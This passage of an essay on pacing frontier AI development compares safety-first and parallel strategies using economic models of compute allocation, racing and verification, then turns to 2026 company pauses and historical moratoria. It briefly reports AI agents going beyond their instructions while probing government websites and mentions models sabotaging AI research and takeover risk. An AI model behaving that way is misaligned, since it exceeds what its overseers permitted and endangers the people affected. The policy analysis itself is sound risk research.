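The factory comparison is limited, though, because designers can finish their design without a mould, while safety researchers may need stronger AI systems to finish their work. Comparing strict order with parallel work in AI therefore requires a model in which safety knowledge builds up while capability rises.

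### A company with three uses for its computers

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers a company that starts with AI able to do all its software engineering and finishes with AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 between those points.

The company's computing power, K, doubles every six months. It gives a share i to customers, x to capability research and s to safety research:

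i + x + s = 1

Capability rises at the speed

v = φ(F) × √(x × K)

where φ(F) grows tenfold from start to finish, because better models do research faster. The square root means that a company needs four times the computing power to double its speed.

Safety knowledge, S, grows each month by

σ × (½ + ½ × √(s / 0.05))

where σ is the productivity of safety research. The company normally gives 5% of its computing power to safety, which makes the bracket equal to 1. Half of the normal learning needs no dedicated computing power, since the company also learns from studying the models it has in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so using all the company's computing power for safety, 20 times the normal amount, makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

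The danger at any moment is the hazard:

hazard = (h(F) + k(F) × v) × e^(−S)

This is the monthly rate at which people permanently lose control of AI, given that they haven't already. The h term is the state risk of having a model that capable, and the k term is the step risk of moving to a more capable one. Each 0.69 added to S halves the rate.

Nobody has measured most of these quantities. Gan takes the most important ones from a worked example by Lifland and colleagues, who said they were highly uncertain about the numbers. In that example, development takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of an AI takeover. Good regulation would cut that chance to about 40%. If the United States halted, China would take about a year to catch up.

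Gan treats the fall from 75% to 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculates that, to produce it, a month of normal safety work would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan also assumes that the company normally gives half its computing power to capability research and 45% to customers, that early safety knowledge fully protects later models, and that the danger ends when F reaches 1. The results therefore follow from one group's judgements and Gan's own assumptions, not from measurements of how dangerous AI is.

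### Learning first

Suppose the government sets a ceiling of 0.0492 on the monthly hazard, which is about a 5% chance of catastrophe each month from three companies together. With no safety knowledge, just having the final model would carry a monthly hazard of 2.82, about 57 times the ceiling. To meet the ceiling, the company has to halve that hazard about 5.8 times.

If it used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the whole task would take about 17 months. The government allows 30 months, which is the 18 that development takes at full speed plus the 12 that a rival would need to catch up. That is enough time if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. If it is less than 57% as productive, even 30 months of only safety research would be too little, and no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

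Under Gan's strict-order policy, called learn-then-replay, the company uses all its computing power for safety research for the first year, and AI capability stays constant. It then develops AI at exactly the pace it would have followed without the wait, so it reaches each capability level a year later.

Because the company's computing power grows, starting late means that capability research needs a smaller share of it. After a year the company has four times as much, so it can do the same capability research with 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and it gives the other 87.5% to safety research.

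This policy stays under the ceiling as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 8%. If the assumed productivity is right, the chance is 2%, compared with 75% at full speed. However, customers get nothing until month 30, so they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

Even this policy relies heavily on parallel work. At the productivity bound, the company gains only about 40% of its final safety knowledge during the year of learning. It gains the rest from safety research it does while developing more capable models. Strict order gives the company a safer start, but stopping safety research after the wait would be a serious mistake.

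The result also depends on whether early knowledge remains useful, that is, on whether an early design settles. If half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by the end, and research on the final models is three times as productive as research on the first, the best time for a year-long pause is about month 9. This is similar to Bostrom's advice to reach the harbour quickly and berth slowly. Pausing at month 9 leaves a 27% risk and pausing immediately leaves 30%, so in this scenario pausing at the wrong time raises the risk much less than not pausing at all.

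### What happens when the wait ends

People who worry about overhang can point out that the computing power that lets a company start late without losing much could also make the late start dangerous. The company resumes with four times as much computing power as it had when it stopped, and the equations don't limit it to a quarter of its usual share.

If the company goes back to giving half its computing power to capability research after a year's pause, it would finish at about month 23 by Gan's equations. The pause would delay the end by only five months, because development would take 11 months instead of 18. Learn-then-replay avoids this only because the company keeps restricting its capability research after the wait, which a ban that expires after a year would not require.

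AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for a limit on computing power to cause rapid progress later. Someone has to lift or evade the limit suddenly, and progress has to be able to catch up to roughly where it would have been without the limit. A good rule can prevent a sudden lifting of the limit by easing it gradually. It can do little if a government makes the whole agreement collapse overnight, which is why Plan A calls for the ability to destroy new data centres if its deal fails.

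Catching up can reduce risk in Gan's model. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a company that pauses for a year at the start and then resumes at its usual 50% share lowers the risk by almost five percentage points, because it moves more quickly through the levels at which simply having the model is dangerous. This result assumes that each increase in capability is equally dangerous whether it takes a week or a year. People who fear an overhang usually reject that assumption, since a sudden jump leaves less time to notice problems. If they are right, catching up could make the pause increase risk overall.

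### Taking the computing power from customers

A company can also do more safety research without delaying anything if it serves its customers less. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines this option with the same equations and borrowed judgements. In the main case, customers lose at most 11.5% of the value they would have received during the 18 months of development, or about two months' worth. The government no longer sets a monthly ceiling, and the company tries to minimize the total risk.

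If the company raises its safety share from 5% to about 15% throughout, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If it instead starts with more than a third of its computing power in safety research and reduces that share as capability rises, the risk falls to 51%, and capability still reaches every level on the same date as before. If the risk at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, the same approach would reduce it to 14%.

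In this model, early safety work is especially worthwhile because it protects every later AI system, and because customers lose less when the company has weaker systems and less computing power to serve them with.

The 51% and the 8% from the first paper are not directly comparable, because customers lose very different amounts of service under the policies and the 8% allows for less productive safety research. The table below uses the assumed productivity throughout and shows each loss as a share of five years' services. It assumes that customers go back to their usual 45% of computing power when development ends.

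| Policy | Longest delay | Services lost over five years | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None | None | 75% |
| Customers give up a little | None | 0.4% | 51% |
| Customers give up much more | None | 2.2% | 30% |
| Same cost, but capability research may slow | 5 months | 2.2% | 14.5% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then replay | 7.5 months | 4.1% | 8% |
| Learn for 12 months, then replay with all spare computing power in safety | 12 months | 13% | 2% |

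Parallel work that delays nothing gives a large reduction in risk for the least sacrifice. But it can only lower the risk to around 30%, because by then customers have little computing power left to give up. Lowering it much further requires slowing capability research, and a five-month delay halves the remaining risk without taking more computing power from customers. Gan found the policies in the three middle rows by computer search, so better ones may exist.

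Whether a company should slow capability research sooner depends on how it uses its computing power now. If capability research takes up most of it, moving one percentage point to safety slows that research very little. In Gan's model, capability research becomes the better source of extra computing power for safety once its share exceeds 64%, however much computing power customers could use. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 imply that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and some safety work, so capability research's share may be lower. Still, it suggests that a company like Anthropic should get some of the computing power for more safety research by slowing capability research.

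### Slowing down without waiting for proof

Both of Gan's papers assume that companies can tell safety research from capability research and that the safety research works. Other rules slow capability research without requiring anyone to show that safety has improved.

The most direct is a compute cap, a limit on the share of its computing power that a company may use for capability research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap of 15% from January 2027. In their example, a company currently uses 64%. Under Gan's square-root rule, cutting 64% to 15% would reduce the speed of research to 48% of what it was. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which progress is proportional to

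(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

This gives 52% if the amount of labour stays the same. The slowdown could be larger, because AI researchers need computing power too.

Larsen and Dean estimate that their cap would delay the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They don't think a year would be enough, and want governments to use that time to agree on something more lasting.

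A waiting period like the one Amodei suggests leaves companies free to train new models but delays their use in AI research. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version as an experiment. A company can also postpone a single training run, as Anthropic did in November. The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of each:

| Rule | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Cap capability research at 15% of computing power | About a year to the intelligence explosion |
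| Wait 60–90 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5–5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait 14 days | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks, respectively |
| Postpone one training run by 6 weeks while research continues | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |

Lifland assumes that the longer waiting period starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which he considers generous. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the project's model separately and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

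These estimates all come from one family of models, and changing a single assumption can shift the forecasts by more than any of the rules would. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted the AI Futures Project's model to allow for AI improving more slowly at judging research whose value is hard to measure. Without any slowdown, AI that outperforms top experts arrives in February 2029 in the adapted model, or in June 2027 if the project's faster assumption is used. The ranking of the rules is probably more reliable than the number of months.

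Limits on computing power would also slow AI progress less if AI could greatly speed up research without needing more computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) describes a simple model in which halving the growth of computing power halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. But this model rules out rapid self-improvement through software alone, which is part of what a cap is supposed to slow. Tadepalli's analysis is more encouraging for supporters of caps. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI, but Tadepalli puts that share below half after counting the computing power Anthropic would have added to keep its faster researchers supplied.

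Caps and waiting periods also slow different stages. Lifland and colleagues point out that a constant cap gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. A nine-month waiting period would allow faster progress then and slower progress later, when research by the newest models would otherwise speed it up the most. With a waiting period, the public would also usually get each new model before the company could use it for AI research, and a model's first chance to sabotage that research would come later.

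Lifland and colleagues consider late time more valuable, because smarter models can help with the safety work. In Gan's basic scenario, early time is more valuable, because knowledge gained early protects everything that follows and never goes out of date. So the more people expect present safety research to carry over to much stronger models, the more reason they have to prefer a cap to a waiting period. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) later rated caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would combine the two if politics allowed, since a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect in the long run.

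Either rule needs someone to check what companies do with their chips. Larsen and Dean want each company to log every computing job, classify it as capability research or something else, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to verify. Work that improves capability would count towards the cap even if it also improved safety. In the longer version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that extra checks could hold the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to cheat. A waiting period also needs this accounting, because a company could secretly use its new model for research on unmonitored chips. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) therefore wants these disclosures to come before almost any other rule.

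### A limit that changes with the evidence

A cap of 15% may turn out to be too strict or too loose. Leicht (2026) thinks in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that it would be a blunder to halt AI and then resume in a worse position. He is more sympathetic to pacing, which he describes as going faster when people are comfortable with security and resilience, and slower when further acceleration would overwhelm institutions.

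Economic theory offers some support for an adjustable limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) studied a regulator who doesn't know whether people will learn about a technology's dangers by developing it, by waiting, or by some mixture of the two. As Gan summarises the result, an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, meaning that it does best when each rule is judged under the way of learning least favourable to it.

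If dangers appear only in use, a complete halt teaches people nothing, and if they appear only after long study, full speed leaves no time for that study. A limit that allows some progress and changes with the evidence should do tolerably well in both cases. It can still fail, because a regulator under pressure may notice every reason to speed up and overlook the reasons to slow down.

The division of the company's computing power may need less adjustment than the speed limit. In his second paper, Gan asks how much a regulator loses by fixing the shares before knowing how well safety research works. For the ten versions of safety research that don't advance capability, the best fixed rule leaves a risk within 0.3 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator could achieve with similar rules. If safety research does advance capability, the gap can reach almost six percentage points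 in the main case, because the informed regulator would have required more safety research.

Lifland and colleagues propose requiring companies to publish their safety work. This is a partial remedy, because a company that used the work to improve its products would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Lifland and colleagues would start with a minimum safety share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capability research, and raise it once the arrangement was working.

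### Which approach suits which work

Strict order works best when researchers can finish the first step with present models, someone can tell when they have finished, and starting the second step too early could do permanent damage. Basic security for a model's weights meets all three conditions.

Working in parallel is better when researchers need each new model to make progress, or when they can easily add their results to a finished model. Classifiers and tests of a new model's abilities are good examples. Stopping all scaling until they were perfect would waste time, because the next model would need new ones.

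Neither strict order nor parallel work is satisfactory for hidden misalignment. A mistake could be permanent, which favours strict order, but nobody can say what would prove that the work is finished. A cap or a long waiting period makes more sense, because it gives researchers time without requiring a test that doesn't exist yet. But if safety research achieved nothing, a cap that held capability research to 7.7% of computing power would raise the risk in Gan's scenario by about five percentage points, because people would live with dangerous models for longer. Taking computing power from customers instead could not raise the risk in that case.

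If safety research proves harder than expected, capability still arrives on schedule under fixed shares of computing power, but with greater danger. A ceiling on the hazard limits the danger by delaying capability. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the company in his scenario needs 25 months of delay to stay under the ceiling, and at a quarter of the assumed productivity it needs 52. The AI Futures Project thinks a rival could catch up in about 12 months.

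## Keeping to an order when rivals do not wait

A developer that waits three years for X may protect nobody if a rival does Y without X in the meantime.

In the earlier worked example, waiting costs 3 units of benefit and saves 8, because X lowers the chance of a 100-unit catastrophe from 10% to 2%. Now suppose there is a probability r that a rival does Y anyway while the first developer waits. If it does, the chance of catastrophe is 10% whatever the first developer does, so on average waiting saves only

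8 × (1 − r)

At r = 50%, it saves 4 units and uses 3, so it is still worthwhile. Above r = 62.5%, it saves less than it uses.

This calculation assumes that the danger comes only from whoever does Y first. That may be right for a takeover by the first superintelligence, but each careless developer might add its own risk. Suppose each developer that does Y without X has an independent 10% chance of causing the catastrophe. The total risk is 19% if two developers go ahead without X, and 11.8% if one of them waits for it. Waiting then lowers the total risk by 7.2 percentage points, even if the rival is certain to go ahead.

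The calculation also assumes that falling behind does no harm in itself. If the first developer lost a further 10 units whenever the rival got ahead, waiting would be worthwhile only if r were below about 28%. People who oppose any delay usually fear a large loss of this kind, such as an authoritarian state gaining the most powerful AI.

Finally, r, the rival's chance of going ahead, may depend on what the leader does. A rival with an 80% chance of going ahead if the leader continued might have only a 50% chance if it saw the leader stop, because it would have less to fear from stopping too. Waiting would then save 4 units, not the 1.6 implied by the 80% figure. But a rival might instead see the leader's pause as a chance to overtake, which would raise r.

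### When two companies can both hold back

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of an AI race in 2016. In the model, developers take less care over safety because they want to finish first. Each developer makes only one decision, so none can react to a rival's restraint.

Two companies can react at every moment in the game that Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Each chooses a speed of development between 0, a pause, and 1, full speed. A safety threshold, which might stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g whatever the companies do. There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and it would permanently end both companies' profits. Until then, each company's profit is

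e^(αA − βB)

where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. The number α measures how much a company gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's.

The companies can race, or they can pace by keeping capability level with the safety threshold. Whether either pattern can last depends on the hazard they face above the threshold. In the simplest version, this hazard is constant. Pacing can then last only if the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and racing only if it is at most (1 − g)α.

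For example, suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a company's profit by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. The companies value profit a year away about 15% less than profit today. The table shows what can last at two speeds of safety progress.

| What can last | Safety at 50% of full speed | Safety at 80% of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Only racing | Hazard below 5% a year | Hazard below 2% a year |
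| Racing or pacing | 5–10% | 2–4% |
| Only pacing | Above 10% | Above 4% |

When racing is the only outcome that can last, the companies gain more from growth than they lose from the danger, but they count only their own lost profits. With safety at half speed, they would race at a hazard of 4% a year, or a 33% chance of disaster over ten years. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also cared about everyone else's losses would find it easier to pace.

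In the middle range, each company prefers to pace if the other does and to race if the other races. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows until a racing rival catches up earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout, and even that small loss is enough to keep it racing. The companies can stop racing by agreeing to pace for as long as both do so and to race if either breaks the agreement. This only requires changing what each company expects the other to do, since both already prefer to pace if the other does.

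Above the upper limit, a leader gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows.

Faster safety progress helps because a company that paces gives up less growth. But it also makes racing less dangerous, since the racers don't get as far ahead of safety. If the danger is zero at the threshold and rises slowly enough beyond it, racing can continue even when safety advances almost as fast as capability. Funding safety research therefore makes an agreement easier to reach but may not make it unnecessary.

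Starting the pause early also matters. If capability is already far above the threshold, the companies would have to pause for a long time while their existing AI stayed dangerous, and the leader may prefer to keep racing. This counts against plans to race to a useful level of AI and then slow down.

Restraint is harder if companies can hide what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that rivals see a new model only when its maker deploys it. The longer a cheating company waits to deploy, the bigger the lead it can build before anyone responds. With safety at half speed and a hazard of 5.5%, as above, pacing can last only if companies reveal new models within about a year. At a hazard of 5.1%, the limit is about ten weeks. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a hidden system is harmless until its maker deploys it. Real systems can do damage during training, which gives outsiders a second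 reason to want to know about hidden ones.

### The prize for arriving first

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing for a commercial prize, using the same equations and borrowed judgements as Gan's earlier papers. Each company improves its chance of the prize by arriving early but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds.

Gan sets the strength of the contest so that each company gives half its computing power to capability research and finishes in 18 months, so the speed of the race is an assumption rather than a prediction. In the model, if the companies instead chose one research share together to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

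By Gan's formula, taking 69 months means giving only about 0.06% of computing power to capability research, so the agreed pace is close to zero at first. This timeline also requires computing power to keep doubling every six months for almost six years. The 69 months is therefore best read as a sign of how much speed comes from competition, not as a forecast.

Removing the contest for the prize would by itself close more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the risk at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, it would close 69%. The contest accounts for less of the gap if companies first have to bear all the danger they create. Averaged over both orders of making these two changes, it accounts for 65% of the gap when the risk at full speed is 75%, and 44% when it is 25%. Liability for harm could therefore help a good deal, but companies would still have a reason to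 race for the prize.

If companies published every advance immediately, both incentives would disappear, because no company could get ahead and each would share fully in the danger its research added. This argument supports Daniel Kokotajlo's wish for companies to publish how they train their models. In practice, companies would publish late or keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read what they did publish.

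One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown. Gan expects that the White House accord won't slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. Even a rule that made every company spend 25% of its computing power on safety would lower the risk only to about 54%.

### How long an agreement can last

A common rule for American companies would not cover China, so *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers an agreement between two countries to stop. It uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because, in the model, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas and has less left to copy as it gets closer.

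Suppose both countries pause and the follower secretly starts again. If it does so at the beginning of the pause, the leader has up to 12 months to discover this and respond. But both countries keep adding computing power, so a secret project that starts later moves faster. If it starts after two years, the leader would have at most 5.7 months.

As the time to catch up shrinks, inspectors have to find cheating sooner, which costs more. In Gan's example, that time falls below 6.9 months once the pause has lasted 18.9 months. From then on, the cost of inspecting enough to deter cheating exceeds one country's gain from cooperating.

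| Change to the agreement | How long countries would support it |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do matching safety research, with checks | 25.5 months |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Not at all |

The pause in Plan A is meant to last five years. Gan's dates depend on assumed payoffs, so Plan A might do better or worse than they suggest. It is more certain that cheating gets quicker as the stock of chips grows. An agreement that also limited new data centres would delay this problem, as would cheaper ways of checking how owners use their chips. Inspections designed for the first month of a pause would therefore need to change as the pause goes on.

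A large difference in computing power between the leader and the follower gives inspectors more time. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up 4.4 months after the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

The AI Futures Project measures the American lead in months. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that computing power is a better measure. China could wipe out a lead of a few months overnight by stealing a model or the methods behind it, but it can't steal the chips in American data centres. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China.

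Parrack estimates that one leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore use part of its lead for safety and security and still keep up.

If the Chinese company gives 64% of its computing power to capability research, the share in Larsen and Dean's example, the American company can match it with about 18% of its own. The 15% cap that Larsen and Dean propose would make American research roughly 10% slower than Chinese research at equal capability. So the American advantage in computing power could make up for most of a severe slowdown, but American companies would stop pulling away.

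Parrack also argues that the country with more chips can run more AI workers, even if both countries have equally good models. If China put half its computing power into research and American companies only matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China for its economy and armed forces.

The argument is weaker if export controls fail, or if China pools its chips while American companies keep theirs separate. A single Chinese project could then have more computing power than the 3.5-fold comparison assumes.

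Slowing down may also delay a developer less than it appears to. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back weeks to months, and that the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace might have avoided some of this, though nobody knows how much.

The case against any delay is strongest if AI's help with AI research can turn a small lead into a permanent one. The United States might then be unable to recover from misjudging how close China was. A government that thought the loss would be large enough could reasonably refuse to wait even if r was fairly low. It would still need to believe that it could control the AI it built, because winning the race doesn't help if that AI takes over.

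In September, President Trump rejected "putting on brakes" because, he said, "we're leading China by a lot" (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). But a large lead would also let the US slow down without falling behind. The same week, Trump had agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety.

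How the leader slows down also matters if the follower keeps racing. Gan finds that a monthly limit on risk, or a waiting period before companies use new models for research, can lower the leader's risk while raising the world's. Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when AI is very capable and the follower can catch up. Reserving computing power for customers and safety research spreads the delay more evenly. Lifland and colleagues value time near the end because smarter models can help with safety work. This reason is therefore more persuasive when rivals slow down too.

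### What companies did in 2026

METR examined Anthropic's research for 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and Amodei published his call to slow down in the middle of that period. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Even the lowest estimate gives no sign that Anthropic was slowing down. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

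This doesn't make Amodei insincere. He asked the industry to slow down together, and much of the acceleration came before he asked. If one company's restraint achieves as little as Gan's model suggests, a company doesn't contradict itself by racing while it asks for a rule that would make it stop. But a company that only wanted its rivals to slow down could behave in the same way. Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause, and its voluntary 14-day waiting period slows it too little for rivals to infer much about its intentions.

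Secrecy makes trust even harder. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the details Anthropic redacted from METR's report were commercially sensitive and useful to rivals (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). Those are good reasons to hide methods. But rivals deciding whether to hold back need to know how capable Anthropic's models are and how fast they are improving. Evaluators could often report both without revealing the company's methods.

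In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It had found early evidence that its Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, and the attack on Hugging Face had exposed weak security. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller runs. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

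*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported in early September that Anthropic had also paused some advanced training.

OpenAI paused again in late September, after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again in future. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, after an 11-day pause. Condon dates the decision to pause to about 25 September, which would make the pause closer to six days. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, saying it had tightened security and barred internet access (Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

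These pauses show that a company will sometimes stop while its rivals continue. OpenAI had a specific precondition that it could meet by itself, and more attacks by its agents would have damaged its own business. The waits were also short. In the worked example, a two-week wait that saved the same 8 units would lose only about 0.04 units, so it would be worthwhile unless the probability of the rival going ahead was above 99.5%. For a three-year wait, that threshold falls to 62.5%, so a company that accepts a two-week wait may still refuse a three-year one.

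## Technologies held back until a condition was met

AI companies' pauses in 2026 lasted days or weeks. Scientists and governments have tried to hold other technologies back for much longer. The records of five such attempts show who set the condition, who was supposed to meet it, and what happened.

| Case | X | Y | Whom the rule would bind | Who would judge X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Better knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain them | Certain experiments that join DNA from different organisms | Scientists, who agreed voluntarily at first | Scientists, then the main American funder of medical research |
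| Heritable gene editing, 2015 | Evidence of safety, and broad public consensus | Births of children with edited genes | Scientists and doctors, but with no power to enforce it | Nobody in particular |
| Nuclear power in California, 1976 | A demonstrated, federally approved way to dispose of the waste | New nuclear plants | Anyone building a plant in California | A state commission, whose finding legislators can reject |
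| Atomic weapons, 1946 | For the US, working international control; for the Soviet Union, a ban on the bomb | The same two things, reversed | All countries | The two sides disagreed |
| Nuclear testing, 1963 | A way to detect secret tests | A ban on those tests | Countries that signed | Each government, for itself |

### Recombinant DNA

By 1974 biologists could join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. They copied the new molecules inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Some worried that a strain carrying a gene from a cancer-causing virus might escape and spread among people.

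In a letter to *Science* that July, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Scientists were to wait until they had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The eleven signers, several of whom did this research themselves, acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

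They had no power to enforce the request, and many scientists protested. Even so, everybody complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

The following February, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work should resume. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of containment to match the estimated risk of each experiment. Researchers wore laboratory coats and didn't eat at the bench at the lowest level, and worked behind air locks and showered on the way out at the highest. Riskier experiments also required bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments still had to wait, including any that copied DNA from highly dangerous germs.

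The scientists expected their first estimates to be wrong, so they wanted strict standards at first and regular revisions. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American research of this kind, turned the approach into detailed guidelines. NIH relaxed the guidelines as evidence accumulated that the experiments were much safer than people had feared. The first major revision came at the end of 1978.

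The wait was workable partly because only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of the American ones relied on NIH for money. The full pause also lasted just seven months, and no company yet had a product to lose. Perhaps most important, the biologists who wanted to do the experiments could themselves meet the condition for resuming them. At Asilomar they realised they could breed weakened bacteria, which they expected to make the work safer "by many orders of magnitude". OpenAI could likewise meet its own condition for ending its pauses in 2026.

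The experiments turned out to be fairly safe, so things would probably have gone well without the pause. But nobody knew this in 1974, and it was worth waiting seven months to find out more.

Critics object that the organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Lawyers and journalists attended, but biologists were largely judging the safety of their own work. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments there until a panel of residents had examined them. The NIH guidelines didn't bind private companies. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* notes that people still disagree about the meeting's wider significance.

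The critics are right about the omissions, but the narrow agenda probably helped the scientists agree so quickly. They could test whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory, but no similar test could settle whether people should alter human genes, a question that came up again forty years later.

### Heritable gene editing

By 2015, a technique called CRISPR had made it fairly easy to change chosen genes in a human embryo. A child born from that embryo would carry the changes in every cell and could pass them on. That December, the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington to discuss what scientists should be allowed to do.

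*On Human Gene Editing*, a statement reprinted in Issues in Science and Technology, said it would be irresponsible to use gene editing to produce children "unless and until" researchers had resolved the relevant questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence similarly sets one condition for scientists and another for the public.

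The gene-editing summit's organisers named nobody to judge whether either condition had been met. They didn't call for a ban or even a moratorium on germline editing (Xconomy's *Gene Edit Summit Leaders Stop Shy Of Call To Ban Germline Changes*), but they said that no proposed use had yet met the conditions and that the matter should be revisited regularly (Relias Media's *Human germline gene editing holds great promise, dire possibilities*). The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human gene editing is a social and political matter* called the conclusion of their statement inconclusive.

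In November 2018, just before the second summit, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, although doctors already had safer ways to prevent infection. The summit's organisers condemned his work. In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), they recalled the 2015 position but also said it was time to define a path toward responsible trials. A group of scientists and ethicists replied in Nature the following March that countries should adopt a moratorium for a fixed period.

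A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019. A third gene-edited child had been born by then. China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

This norm was harder to keep than the one of 1974 partly because far more people could break it. If each laboratory able to do Y has a 0.1% chance of going ahead in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 2% with 20 laboratories and about 63% with 1,000. Frontier AI is closer to the 20-laboratory case as long as it needs huge clusters of chips.

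Still, only one scientist is known to have broken the norm, and most of his colleagues condemned him. A norm that nearly everyone keeps is valuable when each violation affects a few children, even if the effects on them are terrible, but it would be much less valuable if a single violation could harm everyone.

Research on the safety condition has continued because the 2015 statement allowed laboratory work on embryos that would not be implanted. But that work can't show how an edited child will fare at 60. If "safe" means safe over a lifetime, the condition is partly circular, because somebody would have to be born with edited genes before anyone could meet it. Public consensus could be reached without any such births, but nobody has said what would count as consensus or which countries' citizens would have to share it.

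In May 2025, two scientific societies and an industry group for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable human genome editing. Meanwhile, American start-ups were raising money to research embryo editing. One of them, Preventive, announced about $30 million in funding. Congress has used a clause in its yearly spending laws to stop the US Food and Drug Administration from considering trials, but a company could look for a more permissive country. The summit's conditions are vague, and as of 2026 there is still no agreement on who decides whether they have been met. A ten-year moratorium would at least have a clear end date.

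### California's nuclear waste condition

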